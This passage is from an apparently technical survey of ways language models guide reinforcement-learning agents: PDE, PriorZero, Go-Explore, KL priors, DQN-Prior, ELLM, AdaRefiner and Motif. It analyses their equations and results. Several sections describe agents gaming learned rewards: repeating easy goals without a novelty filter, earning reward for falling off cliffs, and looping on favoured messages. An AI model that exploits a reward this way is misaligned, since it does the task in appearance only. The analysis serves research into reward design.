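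The method, PDE for short, starts by looking for such wordings. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, watches recordings of the robot's attempts, describes what went wrong and proposes five new instructions per task. The robot tries each of them ten times, and the program keeps any instruction that succeeds at least once. After ten rounds of this, ordinary reinforcement learning begins. In each attempt, the robot receives either the original instruction or one from the collection. The probability of the original is

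$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \max\left(0.05, \frac{\bar{s}}{0.5}\right)\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a running average of the success rate under the original instruction. At a success rate of 10%, four fifths of the attempts use an alternative wording. Once the rate reaches 50%, none do, so the guidance fades as the robot learns to manage without it.

PDE leaves the training reward unchanged. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, regardless of the instruction. For example, a robot told to "pull the handle toward you" gets the reward if it opens the drawer, but not if it pulls a handle on something else.

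Jiang and colleagues train the policy with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which assumes that the policy being trained chose the actions. But here the policy acts under a reworded instruction and has to improve under the original one. The standard correction weights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. If an action has probability 0.4 under the new wording and 0.1 under the original, the correct weight for the original instruction is 0.25. Because such ratios can vary widely, Jiang and colleagues instead use the geometric mean of the two probabilities, which is 0.2, and get a weight of 0.5. They acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate of the gradient for either instruction, so an update may not follow the objective exactly even though the reward is unchanged. The method worked better than the alternatives they tried, with 59.6% training success compared with 49.6%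 when they updated the policy under the original instruction only.

On a real robot arm, PDE raised average success over three tasks from 15% to 45% after 128 practice attempts per task, while ordinary PPO reached 20%. Each figure comes from 60 test attempts, 20 per task, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. In simulation, finding the alternative wordings added only 60,000 steps to a budget of 15 million. Before training on one set of ten tasks, the robot succeeded 6.8% of the time with paraphrases written without watching it and 29.2% of the time with the wordings that PDE found.

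### Mixing advice into a planner's search

Some agents plan before they move. They learn a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and use it to simulate many possible futures. Monte Carlo tree search organises these simulations as a tree whose root is the present situation. In its usual form, the search repeatedly follows the action with the largest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

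where $Q(a)$ is the average result of simulations through action $a$, $N(a)$ is their number, $N$ is the total number of visits to the situation, and $c$ is a constant. The prior $P(a)$ says how promising the action looks before the search has tried it, and its influence shrinks as $N(a)$ grows.

Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, have a language model contribute to this prior, but only at the root:

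$$P_{\text{root}}(a) = 0.5\,\pi_{\text{WM}}(a) + 0.5\,\pi_{\text{LM}}(a)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{WM}}$ is the policy learned along with the world model and $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's distribution. The root is a real situation with a text description that the language model can read, while states deeper in the tree are imagined lists of numbers with no description. The mixture also limits the damage from bad suggestions, because the language model can at worst halve the prior that the learned policy gives to an action.

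Xiong and colleagues give an example from a text adventure in which the agent kept walking north into a closet and back south. The learned policy still favoured north. The language model gave most of its probability to west, which led back to the hallway according to the game's text. The combined prior got the agent out of the loop.

In PriorZero, the world model and its value estimates train only on the game's reward. The language model also trains, in alternating phases, but its objective includes a small reward for keeping to the required answer format and a penalty for drifting from the original model. PriorZero therefore changes the language model's reward but not the planner's. The language model's advice has a constant weight of 0.5. It also has a lasting effect on the agent, because the learned policy trains to imitate the search, which the advice influences.

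On four text adventures, with three seeds per game, PriorZero learned faster than the same planner without a language model on two games and ended higher on the other two. In the mystery game Detective, it started more slowly but later overtook the plain planner. On 18 levels of BabyAI, a collection of grid worlds with written instructions, its average return was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the plain planner. The whole gain came from one level, SynthLoc, where PriorZero earned 0.96 and the plain planner learned nothing. That level alone adds about 0.05 to the 18-level average, so the plain planner must have been slightly ahead on the other 17, by about 0.02 on average.

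### Setting the starting values

A language model can also supply the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora showed that, for a table of values, this is equivalent to potential-based shaping, provided all actions in a state start with the same estimate. The agent then replaces these estimates as it gains experience, but how quickly it does so depends on whether they are too high or too low.

Suppose each episode ends after an agent opens one of two doors. The left door gives no reward and the right door gives a reward of 1. The agent always opens the door with the higher estimated reward, then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. If the language model starts the left door at 0.3 and the right door at 0.1, the left estimate drops below 0.1 after 11 failures, and the agent then opens the right door and finds the reward. If the model starts the right door at −0.1 instead,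 the left estimate shrinks towards zero but never goes below it, so the agent never opens the right door. Picking a door at random in one episode out of ten would fix this, because the agent would then open the right door about once in 20 episodes.

Overestimates therefore waste some samples, while underestimates can make the agent overlook an action until it tries it by chance. The same asymmetry appears in the theory. In *Can Q-Learning Be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2022) studied an agent that receives predictions of the optimal Q-values before it starts. They measured regret, the total reward the agent loses over all its episodes by not acting optimally from the beginning. Standard worst-case bounds on regret grow with the number of state–action pairs, because the agent may have to investigate every one.

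Golowich and Moitra proved that predictions can shrink this number if they satisfy a condition called distillation. Roughly, the condition requires that every state have at least one near-optimal action whose value the predictions do not badly underestimate. The bound then depends on the number of pairs for which the predictions are grossly wrong. If a model is badly wrong about 500 pairs in a problem with 10,000, the bound depends on those 500 rather than all 10,000. The predictions for the right-hand door in the second case above fail the condition because they underestimate the only good action.

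Their algorithm also guarantees that, even with arbitrary predictions, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The harm from bad advice is therefore temporary, though the total loss may still be large. The result covers problems small enough for the agent to keep its estimates in a table. With a neural network, a designer has to train the network on the guesses before the first episode. Later updates for one state then alter the estimates for others, and a useful guess may disappear before the agent reaches the state it concerns.

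### Choosing where to explore from

In a long task, an agent can waste most of its time repeating the part it has already solved. Go-Explore, an older method that does not use a language model, keeps an archive of the states the agent has reached. It picks a promising state, returns the agent to it and explores from there. Suppose reaching the key in DoorKey takes a particular sequence of ten moves and reaching the goal from there takes another ten. A random agent that can return to the key needs about ten million attempts for each half, or 20 million in all, rather than 95 trillion to find the whole sequence at once.

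The original program chose states by hand-written rules, such as preferring those it had rarely visited. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a large pretrained model instead. The model chooses which archived state to return to and which actions to try from there, and judges whether a newly found state is interesting enough to keep. In DoorKey, it would presumably choose a state where the agent holds the key over one where the agent stands in a corner.

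Intelligent Go-Explore is a search method and does not itself train a policy on a reward. Researchers can train an agent on the solutions the search finds, or from the states it saves, without changing the reward. But training mostly from saved states changes the mix of starting positions, which carries the same risk as letting the model pick the practice tasks.

The model's choice of which state to return to is easy to make safe. If the program ignores the model in one selection out of ten and draws from the archive at random, then in an archive of 100 states even the state the model ranks lowest is selected, on average, at least once every 1,000 selections. Letting the model decide which states to keep is more dangerous. If it discards a state as uninteresting, the agent cannot return to that state and has to find it again by other means before the model can evaluate it again.

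### Penalising disagreement with the model

Regularisation puts the language model's preferences into the training formula. The designer subtracts a penalty that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from the model's. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a single choice between actions with rewards $r(a)$, training maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{p_{\text{LM}}(a)}$$

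where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one action to another cannot improve the total, so $r(a) - \beta \ln[\pi(a)/p_{\text{LM}}(a)]$ has to be the same for every action. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} p_{\text{LM}}(a')\, e^{r(a')/\beta}}$$

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, derive the same formula with Q-values in place of rewards. The agent starts from the language model's probability for each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's Q-value.

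Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0.8, and the model gives them probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The policy that maximizes the reward alone always takes the first action.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of the better action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 0.9996 | 1.00 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the fully trained agent takes the worse action more than half the time because doing so maximises the penalised objective. Always taking the better action gives a reward of 1 minus a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$, for a score of 0.77. Copying the model scores 0.82 with no penalty, and the best compromise scores about 0.85.

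A fixed penalty therefore fails the test for an exploration prior, because it amounts to an extra reward for agreeing with the language model, even though the task reward inside the formula is unchanged. With a small enough weight, the difference hardly matters in this example, but the penalty accumulates in longer tasks. Suppose that only one route of 20 moves leads to the goal in DoorKey, and that the model gives each correct move a probability of 0.1. The total penalty for following the route is $20\beta \ln 10$, or about $46\beta$, while the discounted reward for reaching the goal is 0.82. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.46, so the agent still gains by following the route. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 4.6, and the best policy imitates the model and almost never reaches the goal.

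Both of these weights are realistic. Yan and colleagues used 0.01 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and 0.1 on a text version of the cooking game Overcooked. In their experiments, a small language model trained with the penalty did considerably better than the same model trained without it, so the advice was good enough to justify the bias. They also found the results rather sensitive to the weight, which they did not reduce during training. Letting $\beta$ fall to zero would restore the original best policy, though the agent might still fail to find it in the time left.

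### Letting the model decide what the agent considers

Yan and colleagues' main method, DQN-Prior, binds the agent more tightly still. (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network.) In each state, a language model proposes five actions, and the agent chooses among them according to its estimated values. The method also restricts the learning target to the proposals:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in C(s')} Q(s', a')$$

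Here $C(s')$ is the set of actions the model proposed in the next state. The maximum covers only these actions, so the method loses ordinary Q-learning's protection against bad suggestions. If the model never proposes toggling the door in DoorKey, the maximum never includes the value of toggling, and the agent learns that standing at the door with the key is worth nothing. This changes the best policy the agent can learn, even though the reward stays the same.

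Generating new proposals makes the restriction less strict, although actions that the model never proposes remain excluded. An action with a 10% chance of appearing in each proposal appears in about 41% of sets of five, and one with a 1% chance appears in about 5%.

Limiting the agent to the proposed actions greatly reduces the samples it needs when the proposals are sensible. ALFWorld offers up to 50 actions at a time and rewards only the completed task. On tasks from its training set, the language model alone succeeded 19% of the time and DQN-Prior 62%. The best-known figure from this work, a reduction of over 90% in samples, comes from a setting where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and does not explore. With about 1,200 recorded steps of Overcooked, the restricted learner earned an average return of 1.01, while an unrestricted learner earned 0.32 with about 12,000.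 Both learners used recorded data, so the reduction comes from having fewer actions to evaluate rather than from better exploration. With about 24,000 steps, the unrestricted learner reached 1.33, the highest score on the task, but Yan and colleagues did not report a result for the restricted learner with that much data.

### Wasted samples and skills the agent never tries

When guidance of this kind goes wrong, the usual result is that the agent spends its attempts on the wrong things. Since the reward has not changed, the failure shows up in the ordinary learning curve, as a stretch near zero that lasts longer than it would without advice, or as a plateau below the unguided agent. A written reward can fail less visibly, because reward hacking makes the training curve rise. (The curve is no help either if the task reward itself is faulty, as in the boat race.)

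With its language model frozen, PriorZero's agent improved quickly at first but plateaued below the full system, even in the fairly easy game Detective. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to advice that no longer matched what the agent needed. Their explanation is consistent with the advice keeping half the weight at the root throughout training, though the curve comes from a single random seed. Training the language model does not always help, however. When they updated it from the start, before the world model had learned to estimate values, performance on the long game Zork collapsed.

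In other cases the early lead disappears. Jiang and colleagues also tried PDE on competitive programming problems, where the model being trained was a language model. With PDE, the model learned faster at first, but the ordinary algorithm caught up and finished slightly ahead. An evaluation that stopped at the early checkpoints would have shown an improvement. If the learner can already find successes by itself, guidance mainly changes when it finds them.

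Skills that the agent never tries are harder to see. Yan and colleagues trained DQN-Prior with five proposals per state and then varied the number at test time. On familiar tasks, success rose from 62% with five proposals to 77% with ten, then fell to 65% with 15. More proposals are more likely to include the best action, but they also include actions that the agent never evaluated in training, and its estimates for these may be badly wrong. Training with only five proposals had left gaps in the agent's knowledge that appeared only when it was given more.

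Averages over many tasks can also hide such gaps. Jiang and colleagues reported results for each task in a set of simulated manipulation problems, including 49 on which the robot model GR00T never succeeded before training. PDE learned five tasks that ordinary PPO did not learn at all, but PPO reached success rates of 92% and 56% on two tasks where PDE stayed at zero. On another task, PPO raised the initial success rate from 25% to 64%, while PDE reduced it to zero. Each group of tasks shared a single network, so interference between tasks may have caused PDE's failures rather than the alternative instructions, and ordinary PPO had similar collapses with another robot model. Rewording an instruction can only bring out movements that the robot's policy can already produce, and on 35 of the 49 tasks neither method ever succeeded.

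## Paying the agent for goals the model suggests: ELLM

ELLM (Exploring with LLMs) rewards an agent for carrying out a language model's suggestions, so the agent can start learning before it has a task. Without this reward, a suggestion would help only if it eventually led to the task reward. Du and colleagues published the method in 2023, using language models that are now several generations old. During pretraining, the suggestions determine the whole reward. Afterwards, a new agent learns from the task reward and uses the pretrained agent only as a source of actions to try. The language model's knowledge therefore sets the objective in the first stage and guides exploration in the second.

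### From a game screen to a reward

Most of the experiments used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, finds food and water, and fights off zombies. The game has 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting a diamond, and many depend on earlier ones.

In the original game, a single "do" action means "attack" in front of a zombie and "eat" in front of a plant. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of a verb and a noun, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. Most actions in this version are pointless, such as drinking a furnace, so common sense helps more than it does in the original.

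The table shows one step of ELLM for an agent that has already attacked a cow in this episode and now faces a tree.

| Part of the program | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State captioner | Describes the scene in words | Tree, cow and grass in view; the agent faces the tree |
| Language model | Suggests goals | Chop tree, attack cow |
| Novelty filter | Removes goals already achieved in this episode | Chop tree |
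| Agent | Chooses one of the 260 actions | Chop tree |
| Transition captioner | Describes what the agent has just done | "Chop tree" |
| Similarity test | Compares that description with each remaining goal | 1.0 |
| Reward | Pays the similarity if it is above a threshold | 1.0 |

A captioner is a program or model that describes a state or an event in words. ELLM's state captioner reads the visible objects, the inventory and the agent's health directly from the simulator. The prompt combines this description with a list of usable verbs (but not nouns) and two example scenes with suitable answers. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, then completes the prompt.

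To compare two phrases, a smaller language model called SentenceBERT turns each into a list of numbers, written $E(\cdot)$, and the program measures the angle between the two lists. For a transition caption $c$ and a goal $g$, the cosine similarity is

$$\Delta(c, g) = \frac{E(c) \cdot E(g)}{\lVert E(c) \rVert \, \lVert E(g) \rVert}$$

which is 1 for identical phrases and lower for unrelated ones. If $g^1, \ldots, g^k$ are the goals left after filtering, and $T$ is the threshold, the reward is

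$$r_t = \begin{cases} \max_i \Delta(c_t, g^i) & \text{if this exceeds } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Crafter the threshold was 0.99, so the caption had to match a goal almost exactly.

At 0.02 seconds per query, asking Codex at every step would have added about 27 hours to a run of five million steps. Du and colleagues therefore stored the answers and reused them whenever the same description came up again.

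### What pretraining maximises

During pretraining, the agent receives no reward from the game. It maximizes the discounted sum of the $r_t$ above, which would be zero for every policy without the language model. ELLM pretraining therefore replaces the game's reward, even though its purpose is exploration. The similarity test determines which goals count as completed, so its errors are errors in the objective. The best policy completes as many different suggested goals as it can in each episode, and completes them early, whether or not they lead to anything useful.

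Du and colleagues measured how many of the game's real achievements the agents unlocked per episode, over five random seeds. ELLM agents unlocked about six. An oracle agent, which earned rewards only for sensible goals from a hand-made list, unlocked about nine. The methods that reward novelty all unlocked fewer than three.

One of these novelty methods differs from ELLM in little except the language model. Like ELLM, it rewarded each goal only once per episode, but it counted any verb–noun combination performed on the right kind of object as a goal, including "drink tree" in front of a tree. It also used a hard-coded test of success instead of the similarity score. The gap between this method and ELLM is therefore good evidence that the model's choice of goals mattered.

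Some of that knowledge came from the people who wrote the prompt. The prompt's two example scenes contained seven suggested goals, which covered six of the ten sensible actions that earned the agent rewards. But pretraining went about as well with a different prompt that gave only two example goals and a longer list of instructions, so the examples can't explain the whole result.

Du and colleagues also made the game easier by strengthening the agent's attacks and halving the wood needed for a table. When they undid both changes in a check with three seeds, the ranking of the methods stayed the same. They kept the 260 actions, so the check does not show how ELLM would do with the original 17.

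### Using the pretrained agent as a guide

Fine-tuning continues training the same network on the task reward. In Crafter this worked poorly for every method, even the oracle. Early in fine-tuning, agents often lost all their useful habits, including walking around to reach objects. Du and colleagues suspect that the change in reward caused this. During pretraining the agent received several rewards per episode, so when its usual actions bring far less reward, their estimated values fall and it stops choosing them. Smaller updates, frozen layers and rescaled rewards helped somewhat, but learning was still slower, or the final policy worse, than when training from scratch.

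Du and colleagues had more success with a new agent that starts from scratch on the task reward. It learns by Q-learning with a neural network. Half of its exploratory moves are random, and the frozen pretrained policy $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ chooses the other half. With 260 actions, the probability of an exploratory action $a$ is

$$b(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{260} + \frac{1}{2}\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(a \mid s)$$

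Suppose the new agent's task requires it to chop a tree, and it is standing in front of one. The table shows how likely it is to chop the tree if the frozen policy would do so one time in five, and if the frozen policy would never do so.

| Source of exploratory moves | Chance of one correct move | Chance of two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 1 in 260 | 1 in 67,600 |
| Half from a policy that chops one time in five | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 96 |
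| Half from a policy that never chops | 1 in 520 | 1 in 270,400 |

The guide helps if it picks the right action more often than one time in 260, which a policy that has learned to chop trees should easily do. If it never picks the right action, the agent needs twice as many attempts to make each correct exploratory move, so five in a row would take 32 times as many. Mixing in the advice for whole episodes at a time would limit the increase to a factor of about two, but Du and colleagues mixed it in move by move.

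The reward in this stage comes from the task alone, so the language model's errors now affect how the agent explores, not what it is rewarded for. If pretraining has taught the frozen policy to mine grass, the new agent wastes some moves on grass but gets no reward for it. It also keeps trying every action at random, so no skill is permanently out of reach.

Du and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, from placing a crafting table to planting two saplings in a row. ELLM was the only pretraining method with some success on all seven. Results varied widely between tasks and seeds, depending on what the pretrained guide had learned. Guides could usually place tables and attack cows but seldom knew how to make a wooden sword, so the new agent had to discover that largely by chance.

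The version whose policy takes the current goals as an input performed best on average. In the second stage, Du and colleagues gave this version the sequence of subgoals that each task required, so some of its lead came from a human-written plan. The version without goal inputs received no such plan but still had some success on every task.

### Tidying a room

Housekeep, the second test environment, is a simulated house in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where people would expect to find them. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. The robot has only basic actions, such as moving forward, turning, picking up and placing, so the language model's knowledge applies only to where the objects end up. The researchers asked an InstructGPT model from OpenAI a yes-or-no question about every pair of object and receptacle, such as whether a vase belongs in the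 sink. During pretraining, the robot earned a reward for picking up an object that was misplaced according to the model's answers, and for putting it in a receptacle where those answers indicated it belonged.

The answers varied in quality from room to room:

| Room | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 94.0% |
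| 4 | 66.7% | 87.6% |

The right-hand column looks better than it is, because there are far more wrong placements than correct ones. If a room had 100 possible pairs and ten of them were correct, the accuracies for the second room would lead the model to approve about nine correct placements and nine wrong ones. Half of the goals would then reward the robot for making the room untidier. (Some disagreements are matters of taste. The model approved a vase on the living-room table, which the crowd-sourced answer key did not.)

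ELLM had higher success rates in pretraining than the novelty methods in three of the four rooms. Its lead was much larger in the first two, where the model also accepted more of the correct placements. Four rooms provide only weak evidence of a correlation, but we would expect one if errors in the goals carry over into behaviour.

Fine-tuning worked in Housekeep, where ELLM matched or beat the other methods. Du and colleagues attribute the difference from Crafter to Housekeep's rewards being similar in pretraining and fine-tuning, since both stages reward the robot for placing objects sensibly. The version with goal inputs still got worse when fine-tuning began. It received all its goals as one string of text, so changing a single goal changed the whole input. Using the frozen policy to guide a new agent also worked, although the novelty methods came closer to ELLM than they did with fine-tuning.

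### Rewards for mining grass

Du and colleagues sorted Codex's suggestions in Crafter into four groups and compared them with the goals for which agents actually earned rewards.

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | Make a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
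| Impossible in the game | Make a path | 5.0% | 0% |

Nonsensical goals were only a sixth of the suggestions but a third of the rewarded goals, partly because the agent is rewarded only for goals it completes. Impossible goals never count as completed, and most goals that are wrong for the situation can't be completed because they involve an object that isn't there. But a nonsensical goal like "mine grass" counts as completed as soon as the agent tries it in front of some grass.

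Removing the last two groups would raise the share of nonsensical goals only to about 20%, since nonsensical goals make up 16.4 of the remaining 81.3 percentage points. The rest of the increase means that a nonsensical suggestion was nearly twice as likely as a good one to end in a reward, probably because nonsensical goals are often easy. Grass is common and doesn't move, while attacking a skeleton takes more skill.

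The second prompt made the problem worse. Good goals fell to 34.1% of suggestions and 44.4% of rewarded goals, and 54.8% of rewarded goals went against common sense. Yet the agents did about as well in pretraining as before, and Du and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the suggestions is not perfectly correlated with success. The novelty filter probably explains part of this. If a nonsensical goal is rewarded only once per episode, the agent loses a few steps to it and then has to look for something else.

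### Goals that pay again and again

When Du and colleagues removed the novelty filter, the agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and stopped exploring widely. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of about 1 per goal, an agent that completes an easy goal at every step earns a discounted total approaching $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, while one that completes 22 different goals once each earns at most 22. Repeating one goal is therefore worth more than learning all the others, which is a form of reward flooding within the bonus itself.

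The filter cannot prevent false rewards, which become more common when the captions don't come from the simulator. Du and colleagues tested ELLM without perfect captions by training a captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. The captioner produced full sentences, such as one about building a wooden sword, so they had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.5.

The varied wording of these captions caused both missed and mistaken rewards. On average, the agent missed the reward for 11% of its real achievements. It was never rewarded when it chopped grass, because human captions mentioned the sapling the player collects and not the chopping. However, it often received the reward for chopping grass when it chopped a tree. Goals that shared words such as "wood", "stone" or "collect" were easy to confuse, so an agent could be rewarded for a difficult achievement after an easier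 one with a similar name. Over three seeds, ELLM's pretraining performance dropped but remained fairly good.

Later tests were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained a variant of ELLM in Crafter without the modified actions. They replaced the language model's suggestions with instructions that experts had prepared in advance, and a model trained on images or video and text judged whether the agent had followed them. Because the goals were good, any failure had to come largely from errors in matching the agent's behavior to the instructions. The variant reached 10.8 on Crafter's score, which combines the success rates for all the achievements. Plain PPO, which had no instructions, reached 16.8, and a novelty bonus reached 19.7.

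Huang and colleagues found that the matching model often gave high scores to attempts that clearly failed. It gave high scores to steps done in the wrong order and to half-finished tasks, even when the instruction had "do not" in front of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. In a separate experiment with deliberate errors, adding small one-time rewards in the wrong places did more harm than removing some of the correct rewards. A false reward gives the agent a reason to stay where it is instead of searching further, as it would if a reward were missing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, which had very sparse rewards, may exaggerate the effect.

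Their remedy is to give a single reward only when the match is very confident, and to reduce it for instructions that seem to succeed all the time:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbb{1}[\text{confident match}] - f,\ 0\right)$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of steps in the previous round of training on which the matcher marked that instruction as fulfilled. If it marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled on 30% of steps, a confident match now gives a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. In a grid world with long sequences of instructions, this change raised the ELLM variant's score from 19.4 to 33.6. In Crafter it lowered the score from 10.8 to 9.4. Adding a novelty bonus raised the Crafter score to 13.1, still below plain PPO.

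### The missing pickaxe

Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe in Crafter. The player needs one to mine stone, and needs stone for the better tools that lead to iron and diamonds. During pretraining, the agent received no reward for making the pickaxe, so it had no incentive to learn how.

The program that assigned the reward checked only whether the agent had tried an action in front of the right object. An agent without a pickaxe could therefore occasionally earn the reward for mining stone by hitting a rock. It would have received no reward for making the pickaxe it needed.

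More pretraining cannot fix this omission, because it would only make the agent better at the goals on the list. The second stage can in principle fix it, because the task reward for reaching stone makes the pickaxe valuable and the random half of the exploratory moves includes making one. But each exploratory move has only a 1 in 520 chance of being that action if the guide never contributes it. When Du and colleagues used mining stone as a test task, no pretraining method succeeded with a reward only at the end, so they rewarded each subtask as well.

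The ELLM paper proposed four remedies: combining ELLM with a novelty bonus, telling the language model what the agent has achieved, adding facts about the game to the prompt, and training the language model on data from the task. Later researchers tried versions of all four.

### What later work changed

*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the bonus but adds it to the task reward. Its agent, DLLM, learns a model of the game and practises in imagined sequences of moves. A suggested goal earns a bonus only the first time the agent reaches it in each sequence, and earns less once it has become familiar. This should discourage the agent from repeating what it already knows, and the paper reports that DLLM improved on the strongest competing method in Crafter by 21.1%. However, the bonus is still part of the objective. The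 program also rescales it during training by a running mean and standard deviation, so familiar goals earn less than unfamiliar ones, but nothing guarantees that the bonus as a whole fades to zero.

*AdaRefiner* (Zhang and Lu, 2023) takes the suggested goals out of the reward and gives them to the policy as an input. The policy trains on the game's own reward and can ignore the goals. The system still computes a cosine similarity between the goals and what the agent has done, but uses it as feedback for a small language model that helps write the next prompt. A false match can therefore lead to a poor suggestion, but it gives the agent no reward.

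Zhang and Lu repeated the common-sense count with an agent that earned no reward for following the model's suggestions. They found that 12.8% of the guidance went against common sense, compared with 21.4% of the agent's actions. The similar gap in ELLM therefore does not by itself prove that the ELLM agent was exploiting the bonus.

AdaRefiner scored 15.8 in Crafter after one million steps, while plain PPO scored 4.6. The advantage looks smaller in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares the methods over five million steps in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter with the original 17 actions. ELLM and AdaRefiner both used the newer DeepSeek-V3 in that comparison.

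| Method | How it uses the goals | Score | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No goals | 24.8 ± 5.7 | 13,530 |
| ELLM | Reward | 28.4 ± 2.5 | 90 |
| AdaRefiner | Policy input | 28.5 ± 2.3 | 30 |
| SGRL | Policy input and limits on actions | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 1,850 |

With five seeds per method, ELLM's lead over PPO is smaller than the spread of PPO's results, and PPO ran about 150 times faster. ELLM's large advantage in 2023 probably depended in part on the 260 actions, many of which common sense could rule out. SGRL, the new method in the comparison, avoids most of the delay by having a language model write a program that generates goals. It also restricts the agent to actions that fit the current goal, but lifts the restriction before training ends. Of the four methods, only SGRL had collected a diamond by five million steps.

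The same group later trained the model that suggests goals. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that models without such training give goals that are inconsistent or don't fit the situation. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on two million comparisons between a suitable goal list and a less suitable one. The goals are again only an input to the policy. The resulting agent collected diamonds earlier than the agents it was compared with and had the highest success rate on 15 of the 22 achievements.

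This approach needs a lot of experience before the final agent starts learning. Qi and colleagues collected 90 million steps of play, a third of them in games where the agent started with an iron pickaxe. Those games produced about three quarters of all the observations with a diamond in them, so the researchers supplied by hand much of what the model learned about reaching diamonds. They also found that two standard training methods taught the model to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones almost perfectly, yet the agents it guided improved only a little. As with Du and colleagues' second prompt, the quality of the suggestions did not reliably predict how much the agent would learn from them.

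## Letting the model judge what happened: Motif, ONI and Voyager

In ELLM, the language model names goals before the agent acts, and a similarity score between two phrases then determines whether the agent has reached one. After the agent acts, a language model can also read a description of what happened and judge whether it was good. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) builds a reward this way, on the grounds that evaluating is often easier than generating. The model needs no knowledge of the agent's available actions or of how to carry out a plan, but its judgements become part of what the agent trains to maximise.

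### From pairs of messages to a reward

NetHack is a game drawn with keyboard characters. It generates a new dungeon for each game, which the player explores while fighting monsters and collecting equipment. Between 10% and 20% of screens show a short message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", and Motif uses these messages as its captions.

Klissarov and colleagues took 500,000 pairs of observations from games played by an earlier agent and gave the messages in each pair to Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They prompted it to prefer agents that maximise the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. Llama 2 first wrote some background on NetHack and explained what the two messages meant, then chose the first message, the second or neither.

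A small neural network, the reward model, learns to reproduce these choices. It gives every message $m$ a score $r_\phi(m)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. The scores of two messages determine the probability that the first is the better one:

$$P_\phi[m_1 \succ m_2] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(m_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(m_1)} + e^{r_\phi(m_2)}}$$

If $y$ is Llama 2's answer, with $\varnothing$ for "neither", training minimises the loss

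$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[y{=}1]\ln P_\phi[m_1 \succ m_2] + \mathbb{1}[y{=}2]\ln P_\phi[m_2 \succ m_1] + \mathbb{1}[y{=}\varnothing]\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ln P_\phi[m_1 \succ m_2] + \ln P_\phi[m_2 \succ m_1]\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the network gives "The door opens." a score of 2 and "It's solid stone." a score of 0, which makes the probability for the door 0.88. If Llama 2 also preferred the door, the loss for this pair is 0.13, and if it preferred the stone, the loss is 2.13. If it chose neither, the loss is 1.13, which would fall to 0.69 if the two scores were equal. Training therefore moves the two scores apart when Llama 2 preferred one message, and closer together when it chose neither.

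The loss depends only on differences, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. It might well change the agent's best policy, though, as the small payment for every step did in DoorKey. Klissarov and colleagues fix the scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. They also pay nothing for messages whose scores fall below the median. The agent then receives

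$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon]\; r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the cut-off and $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance pays an eighth of the first and the third a twenty-seventh, so one message can never earn more than about 1.2 times its first payment. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this division, the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which the agent's set of actions did not allow it to use. The count treats each wording separately, so killing a newt and killing a gecko both pay in full.

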